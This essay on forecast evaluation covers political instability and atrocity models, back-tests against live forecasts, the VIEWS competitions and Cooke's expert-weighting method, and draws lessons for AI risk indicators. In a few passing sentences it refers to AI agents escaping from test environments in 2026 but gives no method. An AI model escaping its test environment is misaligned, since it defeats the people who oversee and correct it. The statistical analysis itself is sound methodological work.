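The Task Force chose its variables by how well they separated unstable countries from stable ones. Most civil war research at the time relied on statistical significance, which measures how surprising a pattern in the data would be if the variable had no effect. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared significance with predictive power in two models of civil war. They argue that the field had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance about where conflict would start, and that advice to governments was generally based on statistical significance.

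A variable can be statistically significant and still predict poorly, because a large enough sample makes even a tiny effect significant. In an invented example with 20,000 country-years, half of them in mountainous countries, war begins in 2% of the mountainous country-years and 1.5% of the others. This difference would be highly significant in a standard test (p is about 0.007). Yet a forecaster who flagged every mountainous country would flag half of all country-years and catch only 57% of the wars. The AUC would be 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

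Ward et al. (2013), in *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction*, argue that success at prediction is one gold standard for developing conflict models. They open with one of the most cited articles in the field, by James Fearon and David Laitin, who set out to explain civil wars rather than forecast them.

Goldstone and colleagues tested the variables from Fearon and Laitin's model on the matched samples used for their own Task Force model, with a cut-off that balanced missed onsets against false alarms. The variables classified 71% of onsets and 71% of controls correctly, compared with 82% of each for the Task Force model. But the Task Force had picked its four variables because they did well on those same cases, which may explain part of its model's lead.

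### The test on 1995–2004

For a more realistic test, Goldstone and colleagues imagined an analyst who had the model at the end of 1994. The analyst estimates the weight of each variable from data up to 1994, applies these weights to conditions in 1993, and ranks all eligible countries by risk of instability in 1995. The ranking excludes countries that have ongoing instability, are less than two years old, or have fewer than half a million people. A year later, the analyst adds the data for 1995, estimates the weights again, and uses conditions in 1994 to rank countries for 1996. This continues up to 2004.

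The re-estimation gives the analyst slightly too much information, because a forecast for 1996 based only on what was known in 1994 could not use the onsets of 1995. The real notice was therefore shorter than two years, though a few extra onsets probably changed the weights very little.

The procedure produced 1,246 forecasts over the ten years. In the results below, a warning means that a country ranked in the top fifth of risk.

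| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 |
| Lower four-fifths | 3 | 992 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets, a hit rate of 86%. A random fifth of countries would have contained about four of them, and the probability of getting 18 or more by luck is about two in ten billion. Of the model's 251 warnings, 18 were right, so its precision was 7%, compared with a base rate of 1.7% (21 in 1,246).

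The model got 18 + 992 = 1,010 of its 1,246 forecasts right, an overall accuracy of 81%. Forecasting "stable" for every country in every year would have been right 1,225 times, a much higher accuracy of 98%.

The model was still useful for deciding which countries to watch. Instability followed about one in 14 warnings but only one in 332 predictions of stability, so a flagged country was roughly 24 times as likely to become unstable as an unflagged one.

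The low precision also results mostly from the team's choice of threshold. Flagging a fifth of all countries produces about 25 warnings a year, but the decade had only about two onsets a year. Even if all 21 onsets had fallen in the top fifth, precision would have been only 8.4%. A stricter threshold raises precision a little, to about 11% for the top tenth, which contained 14 of the onsets. In the matched samples, 87% of cases in the top tenth of risk had an onset. Most of the fall from 87% to 11% comes from the change in base rate.

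Whether a government should act on such warnings depends on the action. There were 13 false alarms for every hit, so a response is worthwhile only if it does more than 13 times as much good before a real onset as it wastes on a false alarm. Asking an embassy for a closer look might well meet that standard, but evacuating the embassy would not.

Some of the false alarms were early rather than wrong. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half the countries that enter the top tenth of risk become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. If the model flagged a country for 1996, 1997 and 1998, and the country became unstable in 1998, that would count as two false alarms and one hit. A longer forecast window would turn both false alarms into hits, but the warnings would be less precise about timing.

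### The decade after the test

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model again on later years. In 2005–2014 its hit rate was only 35.3%. The onsets it missed included those in Egypt, Libya and Syria during the Arab uprisings, which began in late 2010. They also found that the model's predictive power had varied substantially over the years and peaked in 1995–2004, the decade the Task Force had used for its test.

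The 35.3% hit rate is still above the 20% expected from flagging a random fifth of countries. It corresponds to 6 hits among 17 onsets. Twelve of 34 would give the same percentage, but only if onsets had become far more common than in the previous decade. With 17 onsets, random flags would do at least this well about one time in ten. The later decade is therefore weak evidence that the model still had some skill, but it does not show that the skill was gone.

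The fall is harder to attribute to chance. If the model's true hit rate had been the same in both decades, a drop from 18 of 21 to 6 of 17 would happen by chance about 2 times in 1,000. This calculation somewhat overstates how certain the fall is, because it treats onsets as independent even though the Arab uprisings spread from one country to the next, and because it starts from the model's best decade, when some later fall was likely anyway.

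The uprisings were a bad case for this model because they took place in autocracies, and the model treats full autocracy as the safest type of regime. However, Bowlsby and colleagues found that the uprisings do not fully account for the decline. A simple calculation supports this finding, since without Egypt, Libya and Syria the model would still have caught only 6 of 14 onsets, or 43%, half its earlier hit rate.

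Bowlsby and colleagues consider three explanations. One is that the causes of instability may have changed, making partial democracies with factions less dangerous, relative to other regimes, than they had been in the 1990s. Re-estimating the weights every year corrects for this only slowly, because two new onsets a year barely change weights based on more than a hundred old ones.

The model may also have been misspecified from the start, for example by omitting a cause that hardly varied before 2005. Baillie and colleagues mention mobile phones and social media, which some researchers think played a part in the Arab uprisings. Re-estimating the model would not fix such an omission, because the model would still have no variable for the missing cause.

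The third possibility is measurement error. Coders have to judge whether a country's politics are "factional", and a change in how they judge this would weaken the forecasts even if nothing changed in the countries themselves.

With only about two onsets a year, these explanations are very hard to tell apart. But Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of the onset and continuation of armed conflict. Chenoweth, one of those colleagues, had co-written the uprisings model, so the group was partly testing its own work. Since the models forecast different things, a flaw specific to the Task Force model probably doesn't fully explain the problems. The researchers conclude that the drivers of instability change over time.

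The mix of events may have changed as well. On the Task Force's list, 9 of the 21 onsets in 1995–2004 (43%) were adverse regime changes without a civil war, compared with 31% of all episodes from 1955 to 2003. In the matched samples, the model classified such regime changes better than civil wars (about 88% correct against 80%), so the test decade was probably a little easier to predict than average.

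A model can become unusable when its data are no longer updated, even if the causes of instability stay the same. Baillie and colleagues report that the data on state-led discrimination have not been updated since 2009, so nobody can run the Task Force model today as its designers published it. An AI indicator that depends on one company's disclosures or one volunteer database could become unusable for the same reason.

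### Choosing a model after seeing the test period

The imagined analyst of 1994 estimated the weights without using later data. But the four variables, the five types of regime and the threshold of four neighbours at war all came from research on data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. Without that research, a real analyst in 1994 might have chosen other variables.

This matters because the team had many options to choose from. Its paper lists 38 of the variables that the team tried and rejected. The more models someone tries, the more likely one of them is to fit both lasting patterns and chance features of a particular period, which statisticians call *overfitting*.

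By a rough calculation, choosing the best of many models can double the hit rate of pure guesswork. Suppose a researcher tries 100 useless models, each of which flags a random fifth of countries, on a decade with 21 onsets of instability. On average each model catches about four onsets, but there is a three-in-four chance that the best one catches nine or more, a hit rate of at least 43%. Choosing the best model could not plausibly raise the hit rate to 86%.

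If each of the 100 models has real skill and catches 65% of onsets in the long run, at least one will almost certainly catch 18 or more of the 21. A hit rate of 86% is therefore good evidence that the model had some skill, but much weaker evidence that it would catch 86% of onsets in the long run.

The true effect on the Task Force model was probably smaller. The calculation assumes that the 100 models succeed and fail independently, but real candidates share variables and tend to catch the same onsets. Also, only about one in seven of the onsets the team used to choose its variables came from the test decade. Four of the 21 onsets provide the cleanest test because they entered the records too late to influence that choice. The model had placed three of them in the top fifth. Random flags would do as well only about 3% of the time, but four cases are too few to estimate a hit rate.

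Researchers can make this mistake even when they hold data back. In cross-validation, they divide the data into parts, fit the model to all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* explains that if researchers use the same round of tests both to adjust a model's settings and to report its accuracy, the reported accuracy is too high, because they have picked the settings that happened to suit the test data. Its main example is a 2016 study by Muchlinski and colleagues, which found that a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) forecast civil war better than simpler regression models. This conclusion did not hold when the re-analysis separated adjusting the settings from measuring accuracy.

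Information from the future can also enter a model more subtly, through its data. Critics of the Task Force model pointed out that coders count low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, as a sign of factionalism, so the model might be forecasting violence from violence that had already begun. Goldstone and colleagues checked this by adding direct measures of protest and violence to the model. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which answers most of the objection. The check does not rule out that coders working years later, who knew which countries had become unstable, were more likely to see factions in those countries.

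Baillie and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with a stricter design. They chose their variables using forecasts made in 1975–1999 and kept 2000–2015 for a final test. Their models use regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last instability. They scored the forecasts by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of warnings that are correct as the forecaster lowers the cut-off to catch more onsets. A random ranking scores about 0.02, the base rate. The model for forecasts one year ahead scored 0.108 on the earlier period and 0.078 on the later one, which is more than a quarter lower but still about four times the score of a random ranking.

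The researchers take this as a sign that the model is not overfitted, because 0.078 is within the range they expected, from 0.04 to 0.18. That range is so wide that the score could have fallen by more than half and still been within it. Their test was also not fully independent, because they took the five regime types from the Task Force, which had developed them using data up to 2003.

There is some evidence that simple models stay accurate longer. For forecasts one year ahead, a model with about 11 automatically selected variables scored 0.038 on the later years, half the score of the three-variable model. But for forecasts two years ahead, the two models tied at 0.084.

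Their models also tended to predict too many onsets among the countries at highest risk, perhaps because instability has become less common worldwide since the late 1960s. A model can still rank countries fairly well after its probabilities have become inaccurate. Such a model is useful for choosing which countries to watch, but deciding whether a risk is high enough to justify action requires accurate probabilities.

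A back-test gives stronger evidence that a model is bad than that it is good. If a model does badly even on years its designers had already studied, there is little reason to trust it on new ones. If it does well, that result is roughly an upper limit on how well it can be expected to do in future. Its future performance is likely to fall further below that limit the more versions the designers tried and the fewer events they had.

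AI indicators are harder to test on past data than political instability models, because there are few serious incidents to test them on and everyone who might design an indicator today has already read about those incidents. Suppose somebody chooses the weights of an AI risk index in December 2026 and then shows that the index would have risen before the escapes of AI agents earlier in the year. The index was almost certain to pass this test, because the designer knew about the escapes when choosing what to measure. Leaving 2026 out of the calculations would not fix this, because the designer would still know about the escapes.

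## Conflict and atrocity forecasts published before the event

Designers can rule out this kind of hindsight with *live forecasts*, which are published before anybody knows the outcome and scored afterwards. Forecasters then can't choose variables that happen to suit the test years, and nobody can code the input data with later events in mind. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) describes a contest in forecasting armed conflict that asked for forecasts of future months for this reason. According to the paper, scoring those forecasts separates useful signals from "illusions of predictability" that come from fitting a curve to past data.

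Live forecasts have weaknesses too. Few events may occur before the deadline, the scorer may choose which record of outcomes to use after seeing what happened, and forecasters who did badly may never publish a score.

Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) have tested one model on both past data and events after its forecasts were published. In 2011 they published yearly probabilities of civil war for every country up to 2050. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* reports a back-test on 2007–2009, in which the model, with a 30% cut-off, had a hit rate of 79% and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the peaceful cases. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compares the published forecasts with events up to 2018. At the same cut-off, the hit rate was nearly 70% and the false-positive rate was 3.5%. Both rates fell, so the model may have distinguished dangerous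 countries from safe ones about as well as before, while giving somewhat lower probabilities.

That is a much smaller decline than the Task Force model's after 2004. But the Task Force tried to forecast only new instability, whereas PRIO's test also counts wars already under way, which are far easier to forecast. The PRIO model missed some new wars, including those in Libya and Syria in 2011.

### Fifteen countries at risk of genocide

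The Atrocity Forecasting Project at the Australian National University forecasts only the onset of genocide or *politicide*, the attempt to destroy a group because of its politics. New cases begin in about 0.5% of country-years. The project's model combined 19 variables, including some that change slowly, such as infant mortality, and some that change faster, such as elections and wars in neighbouring states. The model ranked 142 countries using data up to 2010, and the project named the 15 most at risk in 2011–2015.

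In *Genocide Forecasting*, Goldsmith and Butcher, two of the project's members, later scored the list against three outcome records. The true-negative rate in the table is the share of safe countries that were not on the list.

| Outcome record | What puts a country on it | Countries | Of these, flagged | Hit rate | True-negative rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN warnings | UN special advisers name it as at risk | 12 | 4 | 33% | 92% | 0.86 |
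| Genocide Watch | This non-governmental group moves it up to "extermination" on its scale | 9 | 4 | 44% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Task Force | Coders record a genocide or politicide beginning there | 2 | 1 | 50% | 90% | 0.96 |

The UN row should be slightly better, because the tally leaves out Burundi, which was on the list and received a UN warning in 2015. Including Burundi gives 5 of 13 countries, or 38%.

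The three records disagree because they measure different things. Sixteen countries appear on at least one of them, and only Iraq appears on all three. The UN advisers issue warnings when they see a risk, so a country can enter their record without any mass killing. Their warnings are closer to a second risk assessment than to a record of outcomes. The Task Force's definition requires a sustained policy intended to destroy a group, and its coders recorded no new case in Syria in these years, although the UN issued warnings about Syria every year. A scorer who used only one record could have reported a hit rate from a third to a half, depending on the record.

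The AUC of 0.96 deserves particular caution. It rests on only two dangerous countries, the Central African Republic and Iraq, and it comes from a re-run of the model rather than from the published list. The project had not saved its original risk scores, so Goldsmith and Butcher ran the program again and got slightly different results, probably because of software updates. Two dangerous countries and 140 safe ones make 280 pairs, and an AUC of 0.9643 means that the re-run ranked the dangerous country above the safe one in 270 of them. The published list's AUC must have been lower. Iraq was not among its 15 flagged countries, so at least 14 safe countries ranked above Iraq, and at most 266 pairs were in the right order. In the re-run, Iraq must have ranked 12th or higher. That would have put it among the 15 flagged countries and raised the hit rate from 50% to 100%, although neither the model's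 design nor the events had changed.

The project released the list in August 2012, about a third of the way through the period it covered. The model used no data from after 2010, but by 2012 its designers knew what had happened in Libya and Syria. All four of the Genocide Watch hits date from 2011, before the release. Three countries (Iraq, Nigeria and South Sudan) reached the extermination stage after the release, and the list included none of them. South Sudan became independent only in 2011, so the model could not rank it.

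The list does better against the UN warnings. Nine countries received their first warning of the period after August 2012, and three of them (the Central African Republic, Myanmar and Burundi) were on the list. The model could rank eight of the nine, and a random list of 15 countries would include three or more of those eight only about 4% of the time. The list probably had some predictive skill, but the evidence from strictly live forecasts is much weaker than the published scores suggest.

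Goldsmith and Butcher also compared the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list with rival lists by the political scientists Barbara Harff and Ted Robert Gurr, which each named 17 to 20 countries for a single year. In 2011, 2013 and 2015 combined, the project had 8 hits and 37 false alarms when checked against UN warnings, a precision of 18%. Harff and Gurr had 7 hits. Goldsmith and Butcher report 40 false alarms for them, but the yearly figures add up to 50, which lowers their precision from 15% to 12%. Of the 13 countries the UN warned about over the full five years, Harff and Gurr's 2011 list of 20 included 4, and the project's shorter list included 5.

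None of these differences is statistically significant. Comparing the methods with a simple rule, such as flagging countries with a recent history of mass killing, would have been more informative, because two elaborate methods can perform alike without either doing better than the rule.

The Early Warning Project's next list covered 2016–2020 and left out Myanmar, which had ranked sixth on the earlier one. In 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) describes these attacks as genocide.

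### The Early Warning Project's unscored forecasts

The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, has ranked countries every year since 2014 by their risk of a new mass killing. It defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because the victims belong to a particular group. A new mass killing begins in one or two countries a year. The project's model uses more than 30 variables to estimate each of 168 countries' probability of a new mass killing over a two-year period.

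The project tested the model by building it on data from earlier years and applying it to later ones. About two-thirds of the countries that had a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30. Thirty countries are 18% of the total, so the model did almost four times as well as a random list would. But new mass killings are so rare that only about one of the 30 countries would have one in a given year.

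This is a back-test, and it is the only evidence of accuracy in the project's 2024 report, ten years after its first list. The Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* explains that the project also identifies new mass killings each year, so anyone could compare the old lists with what happened. Ten years of lists would cover about 15 onsets. If 10 of them had fallen in the top 30, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 85%, but that would be enough to reveal a collapse in accuracy like the Task Force model's. An outsider should do the scoring, because the project compiles both the forecasts and the record of killings.

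The probabilities also need checking. In the 2024 report, the average two-year risk was 1.6%, which across 168 countries implies 2.7 countries with a new mass killing. The historical rate the project quotes, 1.4% of countries a year, implies nearly five over two years. Either the forecast was for two unusually quiet years, or its probabilities are too low.

A scorer would also have to decide when each forecast began. The project published its forecasts for 2024 and 2025 on 17 December 2024. It used data from 2023 because most of its sources release their figures months after the year ends. Nearly half the forecast period was already over, so only the forecast for 2025 was made in advance. The ranking did not reflect the violence against protesters in Bangladesh in 2024 or the fall of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad.

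The latest edition, the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025), has the same delay. It covers 2025 and 2026 but relies on data from 2024, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. It ranks Myanmar, Chad, Sudan and India highest. The Wire reports that it gives India a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026, the highest of any country without one already in progress.

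The project leaves out killings across a border because its researchers think they can forecast domestic ones more reliably. A government could therefore kill thousands of civilians in a neighbouring country without appearing in the outcome record. The project also forecasts only new episodes. Seven of the top 15 countries in the 2024 report already had mass killings under way, and their probabilities refer to a further one, by a different perpetrator or against a different group. These restrictions probably make the forecasts more accurate, but they also mean civilians in a low-ranked country may not be safe. An AI indicator that covered only released models would have a similar gap, since the agents that escaped in 2026 escaped from test environments.

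### VIEWS and the rule of "no change"

VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System run by researchers at PRIO and Uppsala University, avoids most of this delay by publishing forecasts every month. Hegre (2020) scored the system's live forecasts for July 2018 to December 2019 and found that they performed well compared with earlier tests on 2015–2017. This is encouraging, although eighteen months is a short time and the team was judging its own work.

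The VIEWS team has also published a simpler score. It says its model correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023 (ReliefWeb, 2025). Large wars seldom end within a year, so a list of the previous year's ten deadliest countries might have done as well. Without that comparison, the figures show very little about the model's skill.

The team's forecasting competitions do include such comparisons. In the first, researchers forecast how the number of deaths in each country, and in small areas of Africa, would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Vesco and colleagues report that the models predicted these changes better than a statistical model the organisers had provided as a benchmark, and that a combination of all the entries did better than the average entry. But Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*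 that, on common measures, most of the entries did worse than a rule that always predicts no change. The two accounts are compatible because the benchmark was easier to beat than this rule.

The rule is hard to beat because most places have no deaths from armed conflict in most months. Hegre and colleagues report that this is true of 87% of country-months, and of 99% of months when the unit is a square of land about 55 km across.

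For the second competition, 13 teams forecast monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 in conflicts that involve a state. They submitted these forecasts in late June 2024. They also made forecasts for 2018–2023 as a back-test. The organisers asked for probabilities of different death tolls instead of a single number, because a single best guess for a peaceful country is nearly always zero, even when there is a real chance of a massacre.

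An earlier version of the article, by Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), describes the main score, the *continuous ranked probability score*, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. For every possible number of deaths, the scorer takes the forecast probability that the toll will be no higher than that number and subtracts 1 if the toll was no higher, or 0 if it was higher. The scorer squares these differences and adds them up, and a lower total is better.

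Forecasters gain little on this score by warning of an outbreak of violence. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance of 120 deaths next month, and otherwise will have none. One forecaster states exactly these odds, and another is certain that nobody will die. In a quiet month, the first scores 0.012 and the second 0. If violence breaks out, they score 117.6 and 120. Over many such months they would average about 1.19 and 1.20, so stating the exact odds improves the average score by only 1%.

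The organisers also used a *log score*, which depends on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In its pure form, it would give an infinitely bad score to the forecaster who ruled out the violence. The choice of main score can therefore determine whether a competition rewards warnings of new wars or good estimates of existing ones.

In February 2025, partway through the live period, PRIO reported that a simple rule called Conflictology was leading in forecasts for both countries and small areas. For a country, the rule treats each of the past 12 months' death tolls as equally likely in every future month. For a small area, it also uses the death tolls of neighbouring areas. The organisers had added the rule as a benchmark after the competition began, and one team had already entered a model based on the same idea. Several models were close behind, so the order could have changed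 by June.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) combined many decision trees to forecast deaths in small areas. It reports that, with very few exceptions, its models beat a set of benchmarks based on conflict history. That evaluation appears to rest on the back-test years, 2018–2023. In PRIO's live standings, the same team's models ranked below Conflictology. A few months of live data are not enough to show which result is more typical, but anyone who had seen only the back-test would have overestimated the models.

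### Why new wars are harder to forecast than continuing ones

Another invented example shows how a forecaster can score well without predicting any new wars. Of 160 countries, 20 are at war this year. Next year, 17 of them are still at war, three are at peace, and two other countries have gone to war. A forecaster who predicts no change has a hit rate of 17 out of 19, or 89%, a precision of 85% and an overall accuracy of 97%, but misses both new wars, which a warning system is meant to detect.

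Wars persist and spread to nearby places, so past violence is the best guide to future violence. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents a model that uses only the pattern of past conflict in time and space. In a back-test, it ranked places by risk more accurately than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used protests, geography and many other variables. The model has no such pattern to use for a country that has been at peace for decades.

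The remaining information is mostly about conditions such as poverty and population, which differ a lot between countries but change little from month to month. Forecasters can use it to estimate where a war might start, but hardly when. Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will start, and Nygård and colleagues found the same in PRIO's forecasts for 2010–2018. The missing information may be about the plans of a few people, such as officers preparing a coup, which no public dataset contains. Some of it may not exist yet, because the people involved haven't decided what to do.

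New wars are also rare, so there are few examples for training or testing a model. The simplest remedy for the scorer is to report a separate hit rate for countries that were at peace when the forecast was made. That rate will be lower and less certain, but it measures what most people want from a warning.

An AI catastrophe would be like the first outbreak of a conflict. A forecaster might accurately predict that AI incidents will continue at roughly last year's rate, but that would be almost no evidence that they could foresee a kind of harm that has never happened.

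### Accurate warnings that went unused

An accurate warning of a new atrocity may change nothing. The Early Warning Project wrote in its 2024 report that warnings "have simply not prompted enough early action" in cases like the genocide against the Rohingya, mass killings that left hundreds of thousands of South Sudanese civilians dead, and attacks on Ethiopian civilians because of their identity.

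Lack of access does not seem to be the main reason, at least in the United States. The Global Fragility Act of 2019 names the project's assessment among the lists that the president may use to choose priority countries. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum says that US officials reportedly use the project's analysis routinely. This is evidence that people read the forecasts, but not that the forecasts are accurate or changed anyone's decisions.

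The project has an interest in blaming its readers for inaction, but there are other explanations. When only one or two of 30 flagged countries are likely to see a new mass killing within two years, a government can reasonably decline to do anything expensive about most of them. A government also cannot learn from the ranking what to do. For example, countries that have not accepted a certain UN human rights protocol are at higher risk, but the project stresses that persuading them to accept it would not necessarily prevent any killing.

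The Central African Republic is a clearer case of a good warning. The Atrocity Forecasting Project ranked the country first on the list it published in 2012, using data from 2010. The Task Force's coders date the onset of mass killing to 2013. The risk was far from obvious beforehand. Goldsmith and Butcher note that the International Crisis Group, which monitors conflicts worldwide, began to signal serious concern only after a coup that year. Policymakers and newspapers took notice of the project's forecasts, but Goldsmith and Butcher mention no action that followed from this one.

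It would be wrong to mark that forecast down just because nobody used it. A correct forecast is also not necessarily useful. Anyone could have predicted in late 2025 that people would go on dying in Sudan's war, and that would have told aid agencies little they did not know. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, points out in a statement published by PRIO that diplomacy and peacebuilding can change the course of a conflict, so a useful warning may later be recorded as a false alarm.

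A scorer can judge a forecast's accuracy by comparing it with events, but judging its usefulness requires finding out what readers believed before they saw it, what they did differently afterwards, and whether that helped. Cases where the forecast and the experts disagreed are the most revealing. The Early Warning Project already picks out countries whose rank differs from what experts expect, so it could score these separately. Governments that ignored the model missed useful information if it was right about most of these countries, but lost little if the experts were usually right, however good the model's overall hit rate.

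## Methods for combining expert judgements

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from panels of experts, because there are no past AI catastrophes to fit a statistical model to. Panel members often disagree by a factor of ten or more, so the published probability depends heavily on the method used to combine their answers.

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out a large city by 2030. Ines says 1%, Jonas 10% and Kofi 40%.

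### Averages and extremising

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1 + 10 + 40) / 3 | 17% |
| Median | The middle answer | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of 1/99 × 1/9 × 2/3, which gives odds of 0.091 | 8.3% |
| The same, extremised | 0.091 squared, which gives odds of 0.0082 | 0.8% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, while the geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to the lowest. If Ines said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would hardly change (16.7%) and the median would stay the same, but the geometric mean would fall from 8.3% to 1.9%. That is a large drop for a distinction that few people can make reliably. An advantage of the mean is that its Brier score is never worse than the average of the experts' own scores.

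*Extremising* means pushing the combined odds further from even, usually by raising them to a power greater than one. The argument for it is good when experts hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone with both pieces should say 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 70%, and squaring the odds of that average gives 84%.

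For rare events, extremising can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 1%, and each finds separate evidence that justifies 10%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should say 55%. Squaring the odds of 10% gives 1.2%, because it moves the forecast further from 50%, while the evidence supports moving it further from 1%. Extremising away from the base rate would fix this, but nobody knows the base rate of AI catastrophes.

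In the blackout example, extremising produces a number below even Ines's, and scoring would hardly reveal the mistake, because it barely separates small probabilities.

Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges causes another problem. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's own range and which both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value is better, because it produces a wide range that reflects their disagreement.

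### Cooke's classical model

All of these rules treat the three experts as equally good. Roger Cooke's *classical model* instead weights them by how well they answer *seed questions*. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formulas.

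Experts usually answer each seed question with three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

The *calibration score* measures how well an expert's results fit that pattern. With N seed questions, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p),

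where s is the share of true values that fell in the bin and p is the share that should have. T is zero for a perfect match. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, so it runs from 0 to 1.

The *information score* rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that extends slightly beyond all the experts' numbers and the true value, then calculates the share r of the interval that each bin covers. The score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the bins, where p is the probability the expert assigns to the bin, averaged over the questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the interval scores zero.

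An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted panel the highest product when the panel is scored as a single expert.

The table applies this to the three experts, using invented results for 20 seed questions and a cut-off of 0.05. In a perfect match, the bins would contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values.

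| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0% |
| Jonas | 1, 9, 8, 2 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 68% |
| Kofi | 3, 8, 7, 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 32% |

Ines gave the narrowest ranges, but half the true values fell outside them, so she gets no weight. The weighted probability of a blackout is 0.68 × 10% + 0.32 × 40%, or about 20%. If Ines had been the only well-calibrated expert, it would have been close to 1%.

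The weights therefore depend on the quality of the seed questions, and questions that share a cause provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If ten seed questions are about different AI benchmarks in the same year, a burst of progress can make a careful expert wrong on all ten. In Calleo's simulations with related questions, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real social science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

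### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Experts seem to differ in skill. In 49 studies with 530 experts, Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the experts failed a test of calibration at the 5% level, although related seed questions may have inflated that share. They also shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts with no consistent skill. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 42 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was above the median for the shuffled panels.

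It is harder to show that weighting improves forecasts. In 45 early studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights 44 times. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison scored the panels with the same formula and seed questions used to set the weights. The comparison has the same flaw as a back-test on data already used in the design.

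In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested Cooke's weights on questions that had not been used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Cooke's weights performed better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to set weights for the other. Cooke's weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke put the probability of doing this well by luck at 0.12%, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins, and the probability of 20 or more is about 0.5%. The comparisons are also not independent, because the two halves of a study share the same experts. Counted by study, Cooke's weights won both halves nine times, lost both twice and split the other two. A result at least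 this good would happen by luck about 3% of the time, which is moderate evidence for the weights.

Cooke objects to Clemen's test because removing a question shifts weight towards experts who answered it badly. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) illustrates this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%, so they deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the panel's combined probability for the missing tail is only 32%. The bias is real, but the example also shows how much a single seed question can change the weights.

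Colson and Cooke set experts' weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 newer studies. Cooke and colleagues added 16 more studies, bringing the total to 42 of 49, far more than chance would produce.

Performance weights mostly improved precision. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither figure is bad, but the performance-weighted panels outperformed the equally weighted ones because their ranges were much narrower. This may be a poor trade-off for a catastrophe forecast, since a narrow range is more likely to leave out the extreme outcomes that matter most.

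Performance weighting also seems to improve single best estimates only modestly. Cooke and colleagues found that combining experts' full distributions cut the typical error by about 32% with equal weights and 39% with performance weights, compared with averaging the experts' medians. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were. The comparison tested the performance weights on the same questions used to set them, so it probably overstates their benefit.

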